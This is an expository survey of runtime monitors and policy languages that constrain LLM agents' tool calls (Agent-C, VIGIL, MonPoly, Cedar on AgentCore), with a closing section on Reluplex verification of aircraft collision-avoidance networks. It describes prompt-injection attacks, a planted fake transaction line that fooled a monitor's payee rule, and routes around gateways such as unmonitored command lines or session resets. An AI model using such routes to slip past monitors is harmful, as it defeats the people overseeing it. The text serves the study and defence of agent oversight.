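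Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements *hyperproperties* in 2008. A hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of runs, whereas an ordinary property can be checked on each run separately. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys logics for stating hyperproperties and algorithms for checking them. Some of these algorithms are for monitoring, but they have to compare several runs.

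Blocking can even cause a leak. Schneider points out that ruling out runs never breaks a safety property but can break a rule about information. If a monitor refused the delivery lookup only for medical customers, the refusal would reveal that a customer is medical. A developer can instead enforce a stricter safety property, such as "never look up a delivery day", but this also blocks harmless requests.

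### Agent-C and the rule about order details

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) describes Agent-C, a monitor that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. Developers write these rules using five basic forms. *Forall* restricts every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call of a certain kind. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires two calls in a given order. Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to facts in a database, such as who placed an order.

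One of their rules is for an online shop, whose agent must identify the customer before it reads an order. Agent-C translates it into first-order logic, roughly as follows:

∀t (*get_order* at t → ∃t′ < t (*find_user* at t′ ∧ *result*(t′) = *owner*(t)))

In words, the agent may fetch an order only if it has already looked up a user who owns that order. The full rule also requires that the order exists. A policy language that evaluates each request on its own, as Cedar does, cannot express the lookup requirement unless the application supplies the history with the request.

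Sofia Li, a simulated customer, wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. With Agent-C in place, the run could go like this:

1. The model proposes to fetch the order. Agent-C looks up the order's owner in the shop's database, adds the proposed call to its record of the run, and translates the record into logic too.
2. It passes the record and the rule to Z3, a constraint solver, which determines whether any continuation of the run could satisfy both. None could, because no lookup came before the first call. Agent-C rejects the call.
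3. The model tries again and proposes to look up a user by email address. No rule forbids this, so the call goes ahead and returns Sofia's user ID.
4. The model proposes to fetch the order again. The record now contains an earlier lookup whose result matches the owner, so Agent-C lets the call through.

If the email address had belonged to another customer, the fourth step would have failed too. In the same task, DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a second language model as a judge, let the agent read out the order details without first identifying anyone.

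How step 3 works depends on the model. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. If Agent-C has access to these probabilities, it can discard only the faulty part of a call and continue from there. Companies that sell access to closed models do not expose all of these probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to reject the whole call and prompt the model again. Both methods prevent the same violations, but discarding only the faulty part uses fewer tokens. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, this method used 359 output tokens per step in the shop tasks, compared with 600 when the whole call was rejected, and the agent completed 42.1% of the tasks instead of 36.5%.

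### What Agent-C's theorems cover

Agent-C releases a call only if the solver returns "satisfiable", and blocks it on any other result, including a failure to decide. Its safety therefore requires that the solver never return "satisfiable" wrongly. Completeness and decidability affect only how many harmless calls Agent-C rejects. Agent-C's rule language as a whole is undecidable because its rules can multiply whole numbers, and no algorithm can determine for every equation with such products whether it has a whole-number solution. Kamath and colleagues limited the solver to two minutes per query.

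Agent-C's main theorem is called "soundness", but it concerns the algorithm rather than a logic. It guarantees that if the record so far complies with the rules, meaning that some continuation could still satisfy every rule, then the record still complies after Agent-C releases a call. A further theorem covers every run that ends normally.

Runs that end in an error state are excluded, and Schneider's limit applies here too. If the rule is "after opening a file, close it", a model can still open a file and then stop calling tools. Agent-C can mark the run as an error, but it cannot make the model close the file.

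### Results in the shop and the airline

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. They used 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, and wrote 17 more for each business in which the customer tries to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. The agents ran on three sizes of Qwen3 and two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in every run and caused no harm under attack. The table shows how three of the models behaved without Agent-C, and how often they succeeded with and without it, where success means completing an ordinary task without breaking a rule.

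| Model and setting | Followed the rules, no Agent-C | Caused harm under attack, no Agent-C | Success, no Agent-C | Success, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 29.4% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 3.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 13.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 11.8% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
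| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 5.9% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Agent-C is designed to block every call that breaks the rules, so its perfect compliance scores were almost guaranteed and mainly confirm that the program works. The success rates are more informative, because a monitor that blocked every call would also score perfectly on compliance. Agent-C raised success rates most for the weaker model, which broke rules in most of its runs without Agent-C. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, the gain is small enough to be due to chance.

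This is a much better outcome than in the study of blocked transactions that Dantas and colleagues review. Agents in that study, which also used τ-bench, rarely finished a task both safely and correctly. Part of the difference may be that Agent-C returns an error message when it cannot obtain an acceptable call, and lets the model try something else.

Agent-C did not beat every alternative on success rate. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, the rule-based monitor AgentSpec had a success rate of 38.7%, though the agent broke a rule in about a fifth of the runs. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, compared with 333 without a monitor.

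### Constraint solving over a finished record

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same solver to a simpler question. It checks agents that use *skills*, packages of instructions, scripts and tools that software vendors supply. A skill's documentation often includes rules, such as "validate intermediate files before using them", but usually nothing enforces them.

In the paper's main example, an agent processes video from a car's dashboard camera. One skill estimates how the camera moved and stores the estimate as M. Another uses M to pick out moving objects. Each call is acceptable by itself, but the agent validates only the final result, not M, so an error in M could make a pedestrian look like part of the background.

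Agent-C checks whether some future could still satisfy the rules, while VIGIL checks only the calls in its record. Because the record is finite, every "some earlier event" in a rule can be replaced by a list of specific events, which removes the quantifiers. For example, if the fifth event uses M, the rule becomes "event 1 validated M, or event 2 did, or event 3 did, or event 4 did". The solver can always decide such a formula.

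The problem is decidable because the record is finite, and this does not depend on a theorem about temporal logic. VIGIL checks a trace, which a program could also do by reading through the record. The solver's advantage is that it returns the smallest set of conditions that conflict with the facts, which identifies the call to block. Rules that require a later action can be checked only when the run ends.

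Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule:

| Monitor | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

AgentSpec and Progent check one action at a time, so they tend to miss violations spread across several calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that are often visible in one call or in the text, VIGIL was no better than the language-model judge. VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge caught 297 with 34. The benefit of checking the whole record therefore depends on the kind of violation.

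VIGIL's errors came from outside the solver. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that archived a file and deleted the original without the required integrity check. The script ran as a single call, so the record contained no separate deletion. In one false alarm, the language model that translates the documentation into logic dropped the word "bulk" from a rule restricting bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment. The translation also takes most of the time, at about 4 seconds per run, compared with 0.27 for the solver.

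*ContrAgent*, a monitor that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, avoids the solver. It uses a version of LTL for finite runs and compiles each rule into a finite automaton before the agent starts. The automaton distinguishes a rule that the agent has permanently broken from one whose required action is still pending. ContrAgent can also check a library of rules for conflicts, because every formula in this logic has an equivalent automaton and an algorithm can test whether the combined automaton for several rules accepts any run. If it accepts none, no agent could follow all the rules.

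### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how much temporal logic adds to simpler rules. They used MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, to check runs that earlier researchers had recorded, and ran no agents themselves. Rules in this logic can refer to data, such as the payee of a transfer, and to time limits, such as "within 24 hours".

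The first set of rules was general and required an approval in the record before any of five types of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. On GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in emails and other content, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On STAC, a collection of attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually, they flagged the harmful last step in 347 of 483 cases.

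Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these figures. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the condition "unless someone approved it earlier" was never met, and the rules flagged every risky action, just as a list of keywords would have.

The logic became useful once a rule referred to data from earlier in the run. In two AgentDojo runs, the agent calls the same tools in the same order to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The payee appears in the transaction history in the harmless run, but in the attack the account number appears only in the text of an email. A rule that flags payments to unknown payees can therefore distinguish the two runs. On GPT-4o's banking runs, replacing the general payment rule with this one reduced false alarms from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

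Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own rule by adding one line to the text the agent reads. The line was formatted like a transaction record and named the attacker's account. In 94% of the flagged banking runs, the monitor now treated the attacker as a known payee. They fixed this by accepting a payee as known only if a lookup by the agent had returned the account number. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The original and revised rules give identical results on recordings without such an attack, so an ordinary benchmark could not have shown which was better.

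The recordings could not show whether approval rules work either. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message and then lets it run, so the user cannot approve anything. In τ-bench, where the customer keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs include permission before a change to the database, but the benchmark does not label attacks. The three collections of agent recordings used to measure detection have no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues tested time limits on logs they wrote themselves. MonPoly correctly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after, but this does not show how often such violations occur.

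A recording also cannot show how an agent reacts to being blocked. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) simulates military medical evacuations in which a planner can continue each time a monitor blocks it. Most missions reached a forbidden state without the monitor, but none did with it. About four in five of the missions in which the monitor blocked the planner still reached an acceptable outcome.

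### What perfect conformance means

A score of 100% means the recorded calls satisfied the written rules. It implies that nobody was harmed only if the events have the right labels, every action passes through the monitor, and the rules cover the harm.

In the replay study, the errors that affected the results were in the labels. The program that sorted tool calls into types matched fragments of words, so "ack", short for "acknowledge", also matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. By contrast, when Kekatos and colleagues ran the STAC cases through VeriMon, a version of the monitor whose machine-checked proof of correctness rules out a class of programming errors, it flagged the same 347 cases.

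Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, sets out the conditions that blocking must meet to prevent unsafe effects. Every effect must pass through a point where the monitor can hold it back, the monitor must refuse every unsafe action and refuse by default if it fails, and nothing else may change between the check and the action. VIGIL's archiving script violates the first condition. Agent-C risks violating the last because it assumes that no other process changes the database during a run. If a colleague in the shop edited an order just after the check, Agent-C could release a call based on outdated facts.

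Ferrando also distinguishes attempted actions from their effects. Suppose the rule is "never request an unapproved repair", and the monitor blocks such a request. The agent has still made the request, so the rule remains broken for the rest of the run. A monitor that blocks whenever a rule is broken would then refuse even approved repairs. To let the agent recover, a monitor has to track completed actions separately.

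No monitor can determine whether its rules cover the harm they are meant to prevent. The shop's rule accepts anyone who knows Sofia's email address, because the shop's policy treats that as identification. Another policy permits refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account, but the condition Kamath and colleagues print for it accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". An attacker's gift card would satisfy this condition, although another rule or the refund tool might still stop the refund. With either the email rule or the gift card condition, Agent-C could score 100% while a customer lost money.

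### Prototypes and products

Agent-C, VIGIL and ContrAgent are research systems, tested on benchmarks and recordings. Ferrando's software is a Python package at version 0.1.0. MonPoly is an established tool, but in the replay study it blocked nothing.

The guardrails that developers ship with agents are mostly simpler rules about single calls, according to Kekatos and colleagues. Some products also check earlier calls. For example, Invariant Guardrails, from Invariant Labs, can match patterns such as one call followed by another, though Xiao and colleagues note that it has neither a formal semantics nor a check for conflicting rules. If such a product blocks a deployed agent's call based on such a pattern, a temporal rule has constrained a learned system without requiring any theorem about a logic.

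VIGIL came closer to changing a system in use. Li and colleagues ran it on 216 test runs of skills that vendors had already released, with dummy programs in place of the real external tools. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which they confirmed as violations. In one case, NVIDIA's instructions for running jobs on a computing cluster set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting expensive jobs after each failure. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem as a real cost concern. If it then added a limit and customers' agents stopped resubmitting, VIGIL's diagnosis would have led to a repair, but the acknowledgement alone does not show that any agent behaved differently.

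## Cedar policies for deployed language-model agents

Products such as Invariant Guardrails block tool calls using rule languages that have no theorems proved about them. Several such theorems have been proved about Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed for access control in general. AWS also sells AgentCore, a service that runs language-model agents and connects them to tools. On 3 March 2026, AWS announced that AgentCore customers in thirteen of its regions could use Cedar rules to control their agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

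### A refund request at the gateway

An agent on AgentCore reaches its remote tools through a gateway, a separate program that holds each proposed call while a policy engine checks it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as untrusted, because it can make confident mistakes and follow instructions an attacker has planted in the text it reads. The post gives two rules for an agent that handles refunds. One permits refunds under $500, and the other forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old.

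Cedar allows a call if at least one permit rule applies to it and no forbid rule does. For three refunds that the agent might propose, the results are:

| Refund | Age of order | Permit rule applies? | Forbid rule applies? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 30 days | yes | no | allow |
| $600 | 30 days | no | no | deny |
| $300 | 120 days | yes | yes | deny |

The gateway denies the $600 refund even though no rule forbids it, because once a customer has attached a policy, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits. It denies the refund on the old order because a forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules, regardless of evaluation order. If the rules would deny every possible call to a tool, the gateway also omits that tool from the list it returns to the agent, so the model receives no information about it.

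The amount and the order date come from the model's call. If the model gets the amount wrong, the shop still pays out less than $500. But if it gives last week's date for an order from four months ago, the forbid rule does not apply, and the refund goes through unless the refund tool checks the date itself. AWS points out that some facts, such as a customer's Gold or Platinum status, can come from a login token that the model cannot alter. A cautious shop would get the order date from its own records rather than from the model's call.

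### How the type checker keeps forbid rules working

If a programmer misspells "orderDate" as "orderDte" in the forbid rule, evaluating the rule ends in an error because no such field exists. Cedar then ignores the faulty rule and decides on the basis of the others, as *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains. Here only the permit rule is left, so the shop refunds $300 on the 120-day-old order. Ignoring a forbid rule grants access that its author meant to deny, whereas ignoring a permit rule only causes an unnecessary refusal.

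Cedar's validator, a type checker, catches this mistake before the rule goes into use. It compares each rule with a schema, which lists the actions and the fields that each kind of request contains. AgentCore generates the schema from the agent's tool descriptions. The paper *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof that the validator is sound: if it accepts a rule, evaluating that rule on a request that fits the schema never produces a type error. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step.

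The theorem does not cover every error. A rule still fails if a sum exceeds the largest number Cedar can store, or if the rule refers to a user or resource that is missing from the application's data. The validator also cannot detect a wrong amount in a well-formed rule, such as $5,000 where the shop meant $500.

### Contradictory rules and silent changes

To answer questions about what a policy means, Cedar translates it into a formula for a constraint solver, much as Agent-C does with its rules. AWS gives the example of a refund rule intended for Gold and Platinum customers, whose author wrote "and" instead of "or". The rule also excludes refunds above $1,000, so it permits a refund only if

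*tier* = Gold ∧ *tier* = Platinum ∧ *amount* ≤ 1000

The solver finds no values that satisfy this formula, so the analysis reports that the rule permits nothing. The mistake in this permit rule would only deny customers their refunds, but the same mistake in a forbid rule would be dangerous, because a rule that seemed to protect Gold and Platinum accounts would never block anything.

The soundness theorem for the translation guarantees that if the solver finds no request of the kind it is looking for, none exists. This rules out wrongly concluding that a policy permits nothing or that two policies permit the same requests.

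A second example from AWS concerns bulk discounts. The original rule permits a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. An editor changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The rule now has an extra condition and looks stricter. To find out whether it is, the solver searches for a request that the new version permits and the old one does not:

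*quantity* ≥ 50 ∧ *limited edition* ∧ *quantity* ≤ 200

The edit silently permits a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version did not allow. A search for discounts that only the old version permits finds nothing, so every discount permitted before is still permitted. The analysis therefore labels the new version "more permissive". It cannot determine whether the shop wanted this, so somebody has to run the comparison and read the result.

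Completeness guarantees that the 73-item order is a real counterexample and not a product of the translation. Torlak (2026) explains in *SymCert* why this was hard to prove. Cedar arranges users and resources in groups, and no group can contain itself, even indirectly. A rule that applies only if teams A and B each belong to the other can therefore never apply, but a solver without this information would return two such teams, which is a false alarm.

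Cedar's translation states the condition that no group contains itself only for the users and resources that the policy can refer to. Stating it for all groups would need a quantifier, and with quantifiers the solver may time out or return "unknown". Torlak proved that the narrower condition is enough, because any remaining circles of membership in the solver's answer can be removed without changing what the policy permits. Without quantifiers, the formulas stay within a decidable part of the solver's logic, so in principle the solver always reaches an answer. In tests on eight published example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible authoring mistakes in three of the eight.

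These theorems hold for every policy that passes the type checker, so they are guarantees about the language as a whole. Unlike the completeness theorems for agent logics, they concern a translation rather than a set of axioms.

### What the designers left out of the language

Cedar has these properties because its designers restricted what a rule can express. Rules have no general loops, no side effects and no memory of earlier requests. They can test whether an order contains a particular product, but they cannot apply an arbitrary condition to every product in it. A shop that wanted to forbid discounts on orders containing any item over $200 would have to calculate the highest price elsewhere and supply it with the request. In the version that Cutler and colleagues describe, rules can multiply numbers only by a constant, whereas Agent-C's rules can multiply any two numbers.

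Rao and Georgeff also gave up expressive power to get a working program, but their theorems then had little bearing on the program that ran. AWS restricted the rule language, so the theorems describe the language customers write in. The requirement of decidability has thus influenced the design of a commercial product, but whether it has changed what any agent did is a separate question.

### Proof effort and bugs

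The Cedar team first used Dafny, a language that tries to find proofs automatically. According to Shah, who worked on Cedar at AWS, this automation was less suited to results such as the soundness of the validator, so the team experimented with Lean. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the model and proofs in Lean took six months. Disselkoen and colleagues count 1,673 lines of model and 5,714 lines of proof. Among other properties, the team proved termination and showed that Cedar denies requests by default, gives forbid rules priority, and reaches the same decision in any evaluation order.

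The proofs exposed four bugs in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed this bug because it almost never generated such inputs.

In 2024 the soundness and completeness of the translation had been proved only on paper. Torlak's Lean version has 2,239 lines of model, which took 158 hours, and 21,747 lines of proof, which took 505 hours. The proofs caught subtle bugs in how the translation handled errors. With this groundwork in place, proving five analyses sound and complete took only seven more hours. Lean's test page *Test "cedar"* shows that several proof checkers accept the exported Cedar proofs, so the proofs are unlikely to depend on a fault in one checker.

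The theorems are about the Lean models, but AWS runs a separate implementation in Rust. The team compares the two every day on millions of random policies and requests. Disselkoen and colleagues report that random testing, including direct tests of the Rust code, found 21 bugs and missed nine others, which have all since been fixed. One of those nine was in the Rust evaluator's test for group membership, which many rules use to decide who has access. An error there could let through a request that the proved model would deny.

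The policy analysis software is also a Rust port, tested daily against the Lean version. Torlak's theorems additionally assume that the solver gives correct answers.

### Blocked calls and corrected policies

The gateway denies the $600 refund by evaluating two rules on one request. This works only if the evaluator is correct and the agent cannot bypass the gateway. The gateway does not use the solver translation, so it would deny the refund even if the translation were incomplete or undecidable. The type checker's theorem is more directly relevant to the run-time decision, because it guarantees that a type error will not cause a forbid rule to be skipped.

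The theorems about the translation matter before the agent runs. AWS says that when a customer attaches policies to a gateway, the analysis examines the whole set, and the attachment fails if it detects errors such as conflicting rules. Suppose a shop tries to attach a forbid rule with the Gold-and-Platinum mistake. The analysis rejects it, the rule's author changes "and" to "or", and the gateway later stops a refund that the faulty rule would have allowed. A sound analysis would then have changed what a deployed learned system did. AgentCore is the first of the systems considered so far to make this possible in a product on general sale.

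It is harder to credit the proofs themselves, because an analyser without machine-checked proofs would probably have caught the same slip. AWS already has such an analyser, Zelkova, which checks the permissions that customers set on their cloud resources. According to Torlak, AWS runs it a billion times a day, although it is not formally verified and its translation is sound but not complete. Cedar's proofs make a difference only where an unproved translation would have given a wrong answer, as it might have with the error-handling bugs.

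There also seems to be no published incident in which this happened, and no public count of policies rejected or calls blocked. AWS names Cloudflare, MongoDB and StrongDM among the adopters of Cedar, which is evidence that companies use the language but not that they use it to control agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that the service logs every decision, so customers could check whether this has happened. The service has been on sale since March, so the gateway has very likely blocked some agents' calls. It is plausible, but undocumented, that some of those blocks depended on a correction prompted by the analysis.

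The best independent figures come from a replay of recorded benchmark runs in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026). The three work at Sondera, a company that makes software for controlling agents. They took an 88-rule policy that other researchers had written for agents handling medical records, had a language model translate it into Cedar, and applied the result to the runs. Among the runs in which the agent used its original tools, Cedar would have blocked all 89 ordinary runs that tried to change a record, and all 34 such runs under attack.

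These figures show that the rules can stop actions, but not that they stop the right ones. A policy that forbade all changes to records would have done equally well. The two rules that applied most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate which patient it was dealing with and to get confirmation before writing. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy Cedar enforced, not how much useful work the agent could still do. They warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

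### Permission without obligation

Cedar's "permit" and "forbid" behave differently from the deontic logic operators they resemble. In standard deontic logic, agents may do anything they have no duty to avoid, so permission needs no rule of its own, whereas Cedar denies any action that no rule permits. If an action is both permitted and forbidden, deontic logic treats this as a contradiction, but in Cedar the forbid rule overrides the permit rule.

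This convention always produces a decision, but not necessarily the intended one. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds of less than $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds of less than $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The gateway can apply both rules, but no Gold customer will get a refund. The analysis is useful here because it shows that the permit rule has no effect.

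Cedar avoids Chisholm's paradox because it has no operator for obligation and so cannot express Chisholm's sentences. For the same reason, it cannot express ordinary duties such as "if you have refunded the wrong customer, report it". The gateway can block a refund but cannot make the agent pay one that the shop owes.

### Unchecked calls and harmful sequences

AWS states that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway. If a developer also gives the agent a command line and a password for the payment system, the agent can issue refunds without Cedar evaluating any rule. Mondl and colleagues also note that Cedar can deny tool calls but not dialogue. A medical agent that is forbidden to write prescriptions could still tell a patient the wrong dose.

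Cedar also evaluates each request separately. The agent could issue five $499 refunds to the same customer, totaling $2,495, because each satisfies the $500 rule. AWS released Dogwood, an extension that lets rules refer to earlier calls, and AgentCore supports it. But InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on these temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Customers who need a running total therefore cannot rely on the theorems for policies that contain one.

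Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions are easy to get wrong. In an example that InfoQ takes from AWS, a policy caps transfers at $5,000 by adding up completed transfers. If an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, the policy allows all three because none has been completed yet. Adding up requests instead would stop the third. Even a correct total covers only one session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier, so starting a new session resets the count. According to InfoQ, rules that require something to happen eventually are still planned for Dogwood.

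### Policies translated from English

AgentCore customers can describe a rule in English and have a language model write the Cedar version. The validator then checks the draft against the schema, and the analysis checks for rules that permit everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. The model uses any errors they find to revise the draft. AWS says this loop makes the policies significantly more accurate, but its post gives no figures.

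A draft can pass all these checks and still mean the wrong thing. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that lets its finance managers pay invoices only during business hours. Somebody must also have approved the invoice, unless the manager is using the office network. For a manager, the correct condition is

*business hours* ∧ (*approved* ∨ *office network*)

A natural mistake is to write the exception as a separate permit rule, which gives

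(*business hours* ∧ *approved*) ∨ *office network*

Under this version, a manager at the office can pay an unapproved invoice at 11 p.m. The rules have no type errors or contradictions, and they permit some requests and deny others, so they pass checks for general faults. The solver could find the late-night payment immediately, but only if someone had given it a separate statement of what the policy should permit.

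Zhou and colleagues tested how often models make such mistakes, using 375 requirements, each with its own formal checks. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of them but passed every check for only 33.6%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.7%. The models had one attempt per requirement and no feedback. These rates do not apply directly to AgentCore, whose drafts go through a correction loop, and some failures may be due to errors in the automatically generated checks. But the results still show that valid syntax is very weak evidence of a correct policy.

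Feedback from the solver helps when the solver has something to compare the policy with. Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model whose policies passed every check for 42.9% of the requirements. This rose to 64.0% when they let the model try again after showing it the failed checks and requests its policy had handled wrongly. Telling it only that it had failed added about two percentage points.

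*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) describes a way to construct the missing standard of comparison. Its program breaks the English text into small conditions and has a person or another model approve each one. It then calculates from the approved conditions which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny, and the solver checks each draft against both. The paper points out that AgentCore, by contrast, checks only for general faults.

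One test used 200 requirements, each with an independently constructed correct policy. Direct translation produced an equivalent policy in 132 cases. AutoCedar, using the same language model, did so in 178 and failed to finish in three. The other 19 policies passed every solver check, but the approved conditions were wrong. In 17 of these cases, the conditions required the policy to grant access that the correct policy denies.

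## Verified neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Cedar's theorems cover the rules around a language model but not the model itself. Researchers in neural-network verification try to prove properties of the trained network. Since 2017, one of their standard test cases has been a set of small networks meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding.

The networks belong to ACAS Xu, the unmanned variant of a new aircraft collision avoidance system. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises its own aircraft (the ownship) whether and how to turn. Its developers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table, but the table is more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in less than three megabytes.

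Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described the networks as an early prototype. Work on ACAS Xu still centred on the lookup table at the time, and there is no public sign that a neural version has flown operationally since.

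### What a proof about a network covers

Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so any number of tests leaves gaps between the tested points. A verifier instead tries to show that the output satisfies some condition for every input in a region, by searching for an input that breaks the condition. If no such input exists, the condition holds throughout the region.

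One property that Katz and colleagues checked covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's at least 960. In these conditions, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

This is a modest requirement. The two aircraft are closing at at least about 1,940 feet per second and will meet in less than a second, while even a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees per second. A proof rules out an absurd advisory, but it does not show that the networks prevent collisions. Katz and colleagues left proving that for later work because it also requires a model of how the aircraft move once the pilot or autopilot follows the advice.

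### How Reluplex searches the cases

Each of the 300 hidden nodes in an ACAS Xu network computes a weighted sum and then applies an activation function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU(z) is z if z is positive (the node is "active") and 0 otherwise ("inactive"). For any fixed pattern of active and inactive nodes, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers can solve quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

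Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two hidden nodes, whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. There are four cases:

1. If only the first node is active, the output is x, which is at most 1.
2. If only the second is active, the output is −x, which is also at most 1.
3. If both are inactive, the output is 0.
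4. Both cannot be active, because x and −x are never both positive.

No case allows an output above 1, so the property holds.

Reluplex avoids most of this splitting. It starts with values that may violate some constraints and repairs them one at a time. In the paper's example, the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All values start at 0. Reluplex raises the output to 0.5, which requires the first node to output 0.5. That node's incoming sum is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too, which requires x to be 0.5. The second node now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as it should, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting any case.

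Reluplex splits a node into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that node five times. It also calculates bounds on each node's sum, and a node whose sum cannot be negative needs no split. After splits on about 10% of the nodes, the bounds were often enough to determine whether each remaining node was active or inactive.

Katz and colleagues proved that the rules of Reluplex are sound and complete, meaning that its answers are correct and that, for every input, some sequence of steps leads to an answer. As with Cedar's analysis, these are properties of a procedure rather than of a set of axioms.

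### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one. The counts in the table are numbers of networks, and the last column gives the total computing time for the checks that finished.

| Situation and required output | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
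| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Distant intruder: "clear" (two properties) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
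| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

The 35 refutations in the second row came from a problem with the property. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable.

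The refutation in the last row exposed a real fault in the network, whose advice for one input differed from the table's. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would correct it. This is almost a case of verification changing a learned system, but the system was a prototype, and simulations had already revealed the discrepancy.

Reluplex also tested the network's robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the advisory unchanged. The results varied widely across five arbitrarily chosen inputs. For one, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 in the network's inputs that altered the advisory. For another, it took four hours to prove that no change of up to 0.1 could alter it.

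### Why the problem is NP-complete

Long running times are hard to avoid, because a network can encode a logical puzzle. In the problem called 3-SAT, the task is to make every clause in a list true, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with alternatives a, b and c, a ReLU node can compute

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

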